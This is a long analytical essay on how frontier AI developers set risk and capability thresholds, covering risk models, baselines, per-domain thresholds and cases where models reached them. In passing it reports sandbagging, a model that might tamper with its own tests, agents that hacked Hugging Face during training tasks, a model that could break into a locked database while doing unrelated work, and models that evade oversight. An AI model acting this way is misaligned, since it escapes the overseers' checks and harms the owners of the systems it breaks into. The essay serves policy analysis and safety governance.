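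There is a good case for setting lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, as Raman and colleagues advise. Once the weights are released, the developer can't control the safeguards, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. A closed model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected might do harm for a month, while an open one could do harm for years as people find better ways to use it.

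The case against starts with the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers examine a model and let hospitals or small firms use it without sending their data to a large company. A threshold near 10.5% could prevent the open release of many models with any real skill in biology. If an equally capable model is already available for download, blocking the next one achieves little. A closed model also poses much the same risk as an open one if thieves copy it or users easily get around its filters, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

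These objections are stronger against a separate *risk* threshold. A death is equally bad whether an open or a closed model helped to cause it, so both kinds of model should have the same limit on harm. Open models then need a stricter capability threshold because their safeguards are weaker, and the developer can relax it if some safeguards still work after the weights are released. For example, a developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data. It could fairly count this omission as a safeguard if skilled testers with the weights tried and failed to restore the missing ability.

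### What companies' frameworks contain

No company has published a derivation like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, scored 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework and found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. Meta scored highest on defining a tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. xAI gives a figure for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but neither xAI nor OpenAI attaches a likelihood to its figures.

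The companies scored little better on the measurements needed to apply a risk tolerance. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. None scored more than 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Google DeepMind scored highest for justifying its pairs of thresholds, with 50%, because it explained why certain capabilities call for certain levels of security.

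Google DeepMind also removed a number from its framework. The second version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of "substantially accelerating" it. The third version still uses "substantially" but omits the example.

These scores have several limitations. SaferAI both wrote the standard and scored the companies against it, and it helped one of the 12 companies, G42, write its framework. SaferAI also calls the standard aspirational. The scores are based on what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Anthropic's score is based on a version of its policy that the company has since replaced.

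A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow good governance from banks and power stations but have chosen not to. They think good methods for quantifying AI risk, by contrast, may not exist yet. If so, telling companies to publish a number won't help much until someone works out how to calculate it.

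### Published risk models

Researchers have started on that work. Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, set out a method with six steps:

1. Choose a few scenarios that represent the range of possible attackers, targets and methods.
2. Break each into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these figures for attackers who use little or no AI.
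4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the figures would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation that draws values at random from each expert's range of uncertainty, over and over, to produce a range of outcomes.

A developer could then claim, for example, "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year", and compare that estimate with a threshold. Because few people know both AI and a field such as ransomware, Murray and colleagues also try out language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. They don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms such as widespread job losses.

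*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to cyberattacks. Its indicator is the hardest benchmark task that a model can complete in one attempt. A network of linked probabilities converts this into the chance of a successful attack and the expected yearly losses. The hardest tasks on the scale are one from Cybench and one from a second benchmark, so the risk model gives the same estimates for any two AI models that complete both, even if one is far more capable.

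Other estimates are more limited. Murray and colleagues describe work by Halstead and Righetti on conditional questions, such as how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled another 10 percentage points of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. With an answer, a company would know what a future test result meant before it had a model that produced one. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid precise probabilities and place each risk in a band that can span orders of magnitude. This represents the uncertainty more honestly but gives a developer less to compare with a threshold.

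Anterola and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to turn expected harm into a common threshold in July 2026. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but most victims never report. They then estimate how much more harm a model would cause if it could complete a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. Older models never completed all 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed them in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

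Under the central assumptions, a developer would have to reduce attackers' access to about 1.5% of what public release allows to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public release of such a model would add about $67 billion in harm a year. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, public release would add about $13 billion, and the developer could allow attackers 7.5% of the access that public release gives them. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion, the developer could allow only 0.75%. Public release would therefore exceed the $1 billion limit anywhere between these two estimates, but the amount of access a developer could allow varies tenfold.

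Anterola and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrative and that they chose many of them themselves. Their comparison is also mismatched, because the $1 billion comes from state laws that apply it to a single incident, while their estimate adds up a year of attacks, most of which would be far smaller. A model could add $67 billion a year in losses from ordinary fraud and ransomware without causing a disaster that those laws cover.

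For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any threshold. There have been few attacks, so nobody can estimate well how often people attempt them or how often those attempts fail. The harms that people most want to limit often have the least data.

### How far guesses can move a threshold

In the virus example, the company assumed ten attempts a year and safeguards that stop 99% of misuse. Suppose each assumption could be wrong by a factor of about three. If there are three attempts a year and safeguards stop 99.7% of misuse, the unprotected model could add up to 56 in 10,000 to the risk per attempt without exceeding the limit, and no amount of help with growing the virus would take it over. If there are 30 attempts and safeguards stop 97%, the model would reach the limit when volunteers succeed 16% of the time.

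The same risk threshold therefore gives a capability threshold anywhere from 16% to none. This range takes the 10% success rates and the division into four scenarios as given.

Some of this uncertainty arises because companies and governments have different information. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and what those attackers are capable of. This makes it hard for a company to estimate the number of attempts and for a government to estimate the effect of the model. Sharing information could narrow the range considerably, though a security service may not want to tell a company how many terrorist groups it is watching.

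Uncertainty also makes it easier for a company to produce the low estimate it wants. Deriving a capability threshold in advance reduces this temptation, because the company doesn't yet know exactly how capable its next model will be, but it can still guess which assumptions will lead to a more lenient threshold.

Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors, including outsiders, estimate different steps, so that nobody estimates the total. For example, one would estimate how much the model helps with ideas for an attack, and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. This makes it harder for an assessor to aim for a particular total. However, small biases multiply, so if each of five assessors reports a figure 13% too low, the total comes out at about half its true value. The split works best if at least some of the assessors have nothing to gain from a release.

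Despite these faults, estimates have an advantage over words such as "significant" because people can notice when they turn out to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts ten times as much damage as before. If damage stays flat, the modelers know they have to revise it. A risk model also helps locate disagreements. Two experts who disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous may find that they differ only on how hard it is to obtain the materials, and then they know what to investigate next.

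### Choosing the baseline

The thresholds in this example limit the risk a model adds, so they depend on what the developer compares it with. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They would state the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a new danger, such as a model that escapes control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

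It is hard to decide whether the baseline should include other AI models. Suppose a rival has released a model without safeguards that adds 5 in 10,000 to each group's chance of success. If the baseline includes that model, the hypothetical company's equally capable model adds nothing further, so the company could switch off its filters and still report a marginal risk of zero.

The problem gets worse if companies may count releases that they only expect. Two companies with identical models could each conclude that its own release adds no risk because the other is about to release. Both would then release, together creating a risk that neither had counted. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

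Several companies have written such comparisons into their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the second, lets the company use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify a release. The version of Anthropic's policy that the researchers scored said the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

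This argument has some merit. If a dangerous model is already free to download, a company that withholds a similar one gives up the benefits and prevents almost no harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. But companies might apply the argument much more broadly than it justifies. It holds only for a rival's model that is already public and that nobody can withdraw, not for one that a rival might release next month or one whose developer could still repair its safeguards.

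Murray and colleagues use attackers with little or no AI as the baseline, so it doesn't move with each release. But as more criminals use AI, researchers will find fewer who don't and will have to rely on older data. A fixed baseline can also lead developers to count the same harm twice. If two similar models are available and an attacker needs only one, each developer would attribute the whole increase in harm to its own model. When several companies share a limit, this error is at least a cautious one, because it overstates their total harm.

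A company could report how much risk its model adds compared with a world without AI and compared with current models. The first figure would show how much of the shared limit the model uses up, and the second would show how much holding the model back would reduce risk. If the first is high and the second is low, the industry as a whole has a problem that no single company can solve by holding back its own model.

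### Should the estimate decide?

Campos and colleagues treat the risk tolerance as a level that a developer commits not to exceed. Koessler and colleagues, more cautiously, think risk thresholds should inform decisions about releases and where to set capability thresholds, but shouldn't determine those decisions until estimates become more reliable. Their caution seems right for now, since two modest errors can move the threshold in the virus example from 16% to nothing.

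A risk threshold that only informs decisions can still have consequences. If an estimate exceeds it, a company might have to tell its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to run further tests with outsiders taking part. Or it could keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given the estimate, because it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or the capability has large benefits.

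That last option is also the weak point, because a company can always find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate. One remedy is to make the company write down its reasons before release and show them to someone who can object. A stricter remedy is to let an estimate tighten a capability threshold automatically, but require outside approval to loosen one.

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that a model crosses when it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack. They use a risk model to explain why it matters that a model can break into a whole network by itself, but they say the threshold would stand even if their dollar figures changed. Without deciding what cybercrime costs, an auditor can check whether a model has completed the attack.

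Even a trigger this simple needs exact rules. Models do better with more computing power, so Anterola and colleagues fix the amount in advance. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, though, one success is enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A developer that could choose the number of attempts would choose a small one, so they want that number fixed in advance too.

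## Should each dangerous capability have its own thresholds?

AI companies test dangerous capabilities separately because a test of one can't always measure another. For example, a study of how well volunteers grow a harmless virus can't show whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that most company policies set thresholds for such capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do so, but they disagree about which capabilities need thresholds, how many each needs, and what should happen when a model reaches one.

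### The thresholds of three companies

OpenAI set its thresholds in April 2025 and was still applying them in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and had amended it three times by the end of May. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical levels for severe harm and Tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

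This table gives the number of thresholds in each domain and what a model that reaches them can do:

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two. High: gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help when connected to equipment | Two. CB-1: helps with known weapons. CB-2: helps with novel ones | Two, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons. Tracked: helps groups with low to medium resources enough to risk significant harm. Critical: helps the same groups enough to add severe harm |
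| Cyberattacks | Two. High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None in its log of policy changes | One. Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| AI research and development | Two. High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant to every OpenAI researcher. Critical: outdoes human research scientists, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it took in 2024 | One. Doubles the pace of AI progress seen in 2018–2024 (April 2026 wording) | Two. Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: can replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
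| Manipulation | None | None in its log of policy changes | One, exploratory. Critical: substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |
| Loss of control | None in the Preparedness Framework | Covered by a written argument in its risk reports | One. Tracked: understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control |

The next table lists the safeguards the companies require once a model reaches a threshold. The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation. At higher levels, a company should be able to keep out more skilled thieves.

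| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: security against theft, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: no further development until the company has specified stronger safeguards | Classifiers that screen for weapons content, and an assessment in its risk reports | Both levels: safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release. Critical: also a safety case and security level 2+ |
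| Cyberattacks | As for biology, but High also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company | – | Safeguards, a review and a safety case before release; security level 2+ |
| AI research and development | High: security against theft. Critical: no further development, as for biology | An assessment in its risk reports | Safeguards, a review and a safety case before release or risky internal use; security level 3 for acceleration and 4 for automation |
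| Manipulation | Usage rules and monitoring outside the framework | – | As for cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | – | As for AI research | Regular risk assessments, with extra safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable |

In OpenAI's separate governance framework, the second and third tiers for weapons and cyberattacks use almost the same wording as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework's tiers for loss of control have no counterpart there.

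Thresholds with similar names can be set at very different levels. A model that tripled the pace of AI progress would cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling, but not OpenAI's, a fivefold speed-up. The term in Google DeepMind's threshold, "substantially", could mean either. Anthropic had to clarify that the doubling applies to the growth of AI capabilities as a whole, not to its researchers' productivity. If research and computing power contribute equally to progress, doubling what researchers get done speeds up progress by only 50%, so the clarified threshold comes later than some readers had thought.

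Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses loss of control with an argument instead of a single capability test. The argument has eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misbehaviour is low. This lets Anthropic use evidence about how a model behaves, which a capability threshold leaves out. But such an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

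### Who the model helps

OpenAI has two thresholds for biology because a model can make attacks more common or make them worse. Suppose 10,000 people have the skills to make a known virus that would kill 1,000 people, and another 990,000 have some basic training. Suppose also that each year one in 100 million of the people able to attack tries to, and that every attempt succeeds.

| What the model does | People able to attack | Yearly chance of an attack | Deaths in an attack | Expected deaths a year |
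|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Helps novices make the known virus | 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Helps experts make a new virus | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |

These models need different safeguards. Limiting biology answers to people who work in recognised laboratories would keep out most of the novices in the second row but few of the experts in the third, because the experts already work in such laboratories.

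Google DeepMind also considers who is likely to steal a model's weights when deciding how well to guard them. It recommends only security level 2+ for its Critical level on weapons, even though defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, because the groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. It recommends security level 4 for a model that can automate AI research, because anyone with the model and enough computing power might quickly build something more dangerous than any of the other thresholds describe. The likely thief of such a model is a government or a large company.

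### Whether defenders gain too

A company that uses a model to find flaws in its own software can fix them before criminals exploit them. A cyber safeguard that blocks too much therefore creates a safety risk, because it also stops people from repairing their systems. A hospital can't fix its patients' immune systems the way a company fixes software, and a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

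Google DeepMind thinks well-resourced governments might want to steal a model with strong cyber skills. It still recommends the same security level for cyberattacks as for weapons, because it expects automated defence and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage from a theft. It gives a similar reason for manipulation, where harm spreads more slowly and society has time to respond.

So weapons and cyberattacks get the same level for nearly opposite reasons. The thieves who would use a stolen model for weapons are weak but the defences against weapons are poor, while the thieves who would use one for cyberattacks are strong but the defences against cyberattacks are better. Different events should therefore make the company reconsider each level. The level for weapons would be too low if a criminal group with skilled hackers started selling stolen models to terrorists. The level for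 cyberattacks would be too low if hospitals and small businesses turned out to need years to install software fixes that a model can write in an hour.

### Misuse, or the model itself

A model that can explain how to grow a virus does harm only if somebody follows the explanation, whereas one that can break into computers may do so without being asked. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour at its High threshold for cyberattacks, but only security and safeguards against misuse at its High threshold for biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the forum analysis, points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misbehaviour, and its author is moderately worried about where OpenAI set the cyber threshold. If that threshold is too high, these safeguards will also come too late.

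The source of the harm also affects testing. To measure misuse, testers have to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. OpenAI does this by testing a version that almost never refuses and giving it the best available tools. Even so, outsiders may put in more effort or find a better method later. Google DeepMind doesn't expect this problem with AI research, because it doubts that any outside group will work much harder than Google at using its models for research. It can therefore consider how much its own work has sped up, as well as test scores.

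To assess harm from the model itself, testers have to find out what it tends to do as well as what it can do, and consider whether it is hiding its abilities. OpenAI calls this hiding "sandbagging" and suggests that testers either overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

### Release, or training

If only employees can use a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, the main risks are theft and a malicious employee, so most safeguards can wait until release. But a model that acts on computers can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a set of hacking tasks compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

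OpenAI has since moved many of its safeguards to an earlier stage. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used to monitor the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and relies more on the model's own good behaviour as access widens.

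Google DeepMind treats cyberattacks only as misuse, so a model that reaches its cyber threshold needs deployment safeguards before external release but not before internal use. If the model also reaches the threshold for evading oversight, its internal use is assessed separately. This should catch a model that hacks and conceals it, but might miss one that hacks openly to get a high test score. OpenAI's approach is better here, because a model that can hack threatens outsiders both before and after release.

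Anthropic appears to agree that internal use deserves at least as much attention. It claims in its risk report that the kinds of misbehaviour it considers are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use.

### Deciding which capabilities to track

A company can't write thresholds for every conceivable danger. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

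| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm |
| Measurable | Tests can follow the capability closely |
| Severe | The harm could meet OpenAI's definition of severe, such as thousands of deaths |
| Net new | People couldn't cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can prevent it once it has begun |

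The second criterion is the most questionable. It can exclude a danger just because nobody has found a way to test for it. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, even though its analysis suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe. Much of the necessary expertise is classified, so the company can't fully study the problem by itself. It also noted that anyone trying to build a bomb would still have trouble getting fissile material.

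OpenAI puts some dangers into "research categories", for which it lists possible responses but sets no thresholds. In 2025 there were five: nuclear and radiological weapons, acting alone over long periods, hiding abilities in tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and spreading without human help. A research category is sensible for a danger that a company takes seriously but can't yet measure, but nothing forces the company to finish the research and set a threshold.

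### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 and didn't make it a research category. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would address persuasion risks through its rules against political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations that used its products.

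The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but pointed to what the old framework had meant by Critical: a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. No response by society could cope with that, he argued, even with advance warning. Mowshowitz also thought that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become problems. (He reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category, though a chatbot's opinion is not much evidence.)

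OpenAI's argument works for the persuasion that people worried about in 2025, such as fake accounts and automated political messages, but not for the old Critical threshold. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could talk an engineer into shutting down a power grid, which would cause severe and immediate harm. Such a model may not be possible, and OpenAI might reasonably have said that it lacked a good test. But under its own rules, that would have been a reason to make persuasion a research category.

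Google DeepMind kept a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. Keeping the threshold has little downside and means someone at the company continues to work on tests. OpenAI now has to consider harmful manipulation anyway, because the EU code covers it.

### What separate thresholds do well

Models don't become dangerous in every domain at once. Suppose a company had only one threshold, on a general test of ability, and its models usually became dangerous at hacking when they scored 70 and at biology when they scored 85. A threshold of 70 would put biology filters on models that didn't need them, and a threshold of 85 would miss some models that were dangerous at hacking. A model trained mostly on code might become dangerous at hacking at only 60, and both thresholds would miss it. Perplexity, the general measure in OpenAI's proposal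 for industry-wide thresholds, has the same drawback.

Separate thresholds also allow tests that resemble the actual threat. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include problems that come up in the laboratory. For Astra, OpenAI asked experts to test whether the model could break out of a well-defended browser and take control of the underlying computer, and it did. Unlike a general score, a failure in tests like these helps show which stage would stop an attacker.

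Targeted safeguards block fewer harmless questions than general ones. Suppose 3% of questions to a model are about biology, and a biology filter wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It would wrongly block about 0.15% of all questions. A filter with the same error rate on every subject would wrongly block about 5%, or 33 times as many.

A company can also test a narrow safeguard more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a system that automatically looks for ways past the company's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. In October 2026 it announced that it had met this goal, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison doesn't show how well the company's other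 safeguards work.

### Equal labels, unequal risks

OpenAI uses "High" both for a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon and for one that works like a good research assistant. The first could contribute directly to thousands of deaths. OpenAI describes the second as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says it needs to have made progress on safety and security by that point. Both thresholds are useful, but someone who reads that a model is "High in two categories" can't tell how worried to be.

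Google DeepMind's wording is easier to compare across domains because it defines its Critical levels for weapons and for cyberattacks by the same result, additional expected harm "at severe scale". But no test measures this result directly, so the company's staff have to decide which scores correspond to it. OpenAI describes things that a tester can watch a model do, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw without human help, but its wording doesn't ensure that High is equally dangerous in each domain.

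A company could have both advantages if it derived each capability threshold from the same limit on risk and published the concrete test for each one. Until risk estimates are good enough for that, it would help to name thresholds after the action they require, such as "secure the weights" or "don't release without filters". These names are clumsier than "High", but harder to confuse with each other.

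### Capabilities that combine

Suppose an attacker targets a hospital by first tricking an employee into giving up a password and then exploiting a flaw in the network. The hospital's AI supplier sets a threshold of 50% success on each step.

| Model | Tricks the employee | Exploits the flaw | Completes the attack | Over a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 20% | No |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% | Yes |

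Model A is more than three times as likely to complete the attack, but only model B gets extra safeguards. The supplier could fix this by testing the whole attack. It could also lower the threshold for one part of the attack when a model comes close to the threshold for the other part, which takes less work but is cruder.

OpenAI discusses a more serious combination, a model that can both hack and act alone for long periods. Such a model might get past the company's isolation and monitoring, which would make it hard to track or reduce any of the model's other risks. OpenAI's framework partly deals with this. If a model is High in any category and testers find that it can undermine safeguards, the framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability.

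The companies have drawn the boundaries between domains in different places because of such links. In 2025, OpenAI split its autonomy category into self-improvement, acting alone over long periods, and surviving and spreading without help. It reasoned that self-improvement was a distinct danger that needed its own tests. Google DeepMind instead merged its domains for AI research and misalignment in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the commentary on that version. Separate domains make testing easier, but they also make it easier to overlook that a model skilled at AI research could weaken the controls on its successors. A company that keeps these domains separate therefore needs at least one test that covers both AI research and misalignment.

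### Dangers that nobody listed

Thresholds for particular domains miss dangers outside those domains. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* describes a draft law that Anthropic has been proposing to American legislators. The law would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. But the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. On that description, a model that helped someone make nerve gas would not qualify, even if the gas could kill more than 50 people.

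With a short list of dangerous capabilities, companies know what to test for, and a government can't block a model because of a vague fear. But companies and governments tend to copy one another's lists, so a danger missing from one list may be missing from all of them.

Companies can reduce this problem without writing dozens of thresholds. Google DeepMind checks whether each updated version of a model has improved materially on general tests before deciding whether to repeat its more specific tests. If the improvement is unusually large, it could also ask specialists to look for dangers in subjects that aren't on its list.

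### When a model passes only one threshold

The invented company has trained a second model, mostly on code. It can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended businesses, so it is over the company's threshold for cyberattacks. It is well below the threshold for biology, because novices do barely better with it than with a search engine, and well below the threshold for AI research, because it is a mediocre research assistant.

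The company could treat the whole model as dangerous, or it could restrict only the hacking. Neither is quite right, because some safeguards apply to a subject and others apply to the model as a whole:

| Safeguard | What it should cover |
|---|---|
| Filters on requests for help with attacks | Cyber requests only |
| Identity checks | Customers who want advanced cyber work |
| Security against theft | The whole model, since a thief gets all of it |
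| Monitoring of what the model does | Every task in which it can run code or use other tools |
| Isolation during training and tests | Every run in which it can use tools, whatever the subject |
| Filters on biology answers | Nothing yet |

A model has only one set of weights, so the company has to protect them at the strictest security level that any domain requires. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reached the thresholds for both cyberattacks and AI acceleration would need security level 3, even if the company sold it only as a cybersecurity product.

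Monitoring has to be broad because a model may use its hacking skills on a task unrelated to hacking. A model asked to collect sales figures, for example, might break into the database if it finds it locked. Monitoring therefore affects ordinary customers too. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that didn't seem directly related to cybersecurity. Targeting safeguards therefore helps much less with dangers that come from the model itself than with those that come from its users.

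The company can leave out the biology filters for now. But it should check that the biology test results are reliable, since a model that is good at breaking into computers might have tampered with the test. It should also repeat the biology tests if it trains the model on scientific papers or connects it to laboratory equipment, because either change could take the model over the second threshold even if its hacking doesn't improve.

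## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Before 2025, companies' thresholds were mostly plans for models that nobody had built. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both placed models at levels that call for stronger safeguards. These are the main cases:

| Date | Model | Level | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It could no longer rule the level out |
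| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, for biology | It had no definitive evidence, but took the precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, for cyberattacks | It took the same precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cyberattacks | The model meets the threshold |

The companies released all four models with extra safeguards. Only for Astra did the company conclude that the model had actually reached the level.

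### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy at the time used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. The policy required the ASL-3 set for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make one of these weapons. That set had one standard for security against theft and another for preventing misuse. Anthropic had been able to rule out this level of help for every earlier model. It couldn't rule it out for Claude Opus 4, though it hadn't established that the model could provide it.

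The first version of Anthropic's policy was meant to prevent such doubt with a safety buffer: tests would flag a model while it was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. By October 2024, Anthropic had conceded that its techniques couldn't predict that distance with confidence, and that it was relying on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic was better prepared with safeguards against misuse. In the same month, seven months before it needed them, it published a non-binding plan with four layers: limits on which customers could have looser settings, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Tiers are supposed to work this way, with safeguards planned before a model needs them.

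Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3. It changed a footnote that listed the attackers the standard didn't have to stop. The footnote had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version covered all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee who stole the model for private gain. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been realistic, since such employees are very hard to stop, but it means the requirement was not quite fixed in advance.

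### OpenAI's two precautions

In June 2025, OpenAI said that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and that it was strengthening safeguards, testing and security. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

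If a model is rated High, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

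OpenAI took the same approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. It relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers, and finding and disrupting abusers afterwards. OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since.

Precaution makes sense when the next tier's safeguards are a fairly small burden. If leaving a dangerous model unfiltered would be 50 times as bad as putting unnecessary filters on a harmless one, a company should add the filters whenever it thinks there is more than about a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold. In practice, it should add them unless it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

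The drawback of assigning a rating as a precaution is that the real threshold becomes lower than the written one, by an amount that depends on how much doubt the company has. The public also doesn't learn whether the model has the dangerous ability. After several models have received the same precautionary rating, the public can't tell from it which one was the first that could actually help a novice make a weapon.

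### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Erring on the side of caution is harder to justify when the next tier requires much more. If unnecessary safeguards cost ten times as much as in the example above, and the harm from a mistake stays the same, the company should apply them only when the chance that they are needed is above about 17%. It then needs an estimate of that chance, rather than just the absence of proof. A more dangerous model could do more harm, which would lower the 17% figure. But the company bears most of the cost of unnecessary safeguards, while everyone shares the harm if it leaves out necessary ones.

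Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold covers models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursued its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. The company therefore did much of the work the higher tier required without having to decide whether a model belonged there, which was sensible because it could no longer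 tell where the threshold lay.

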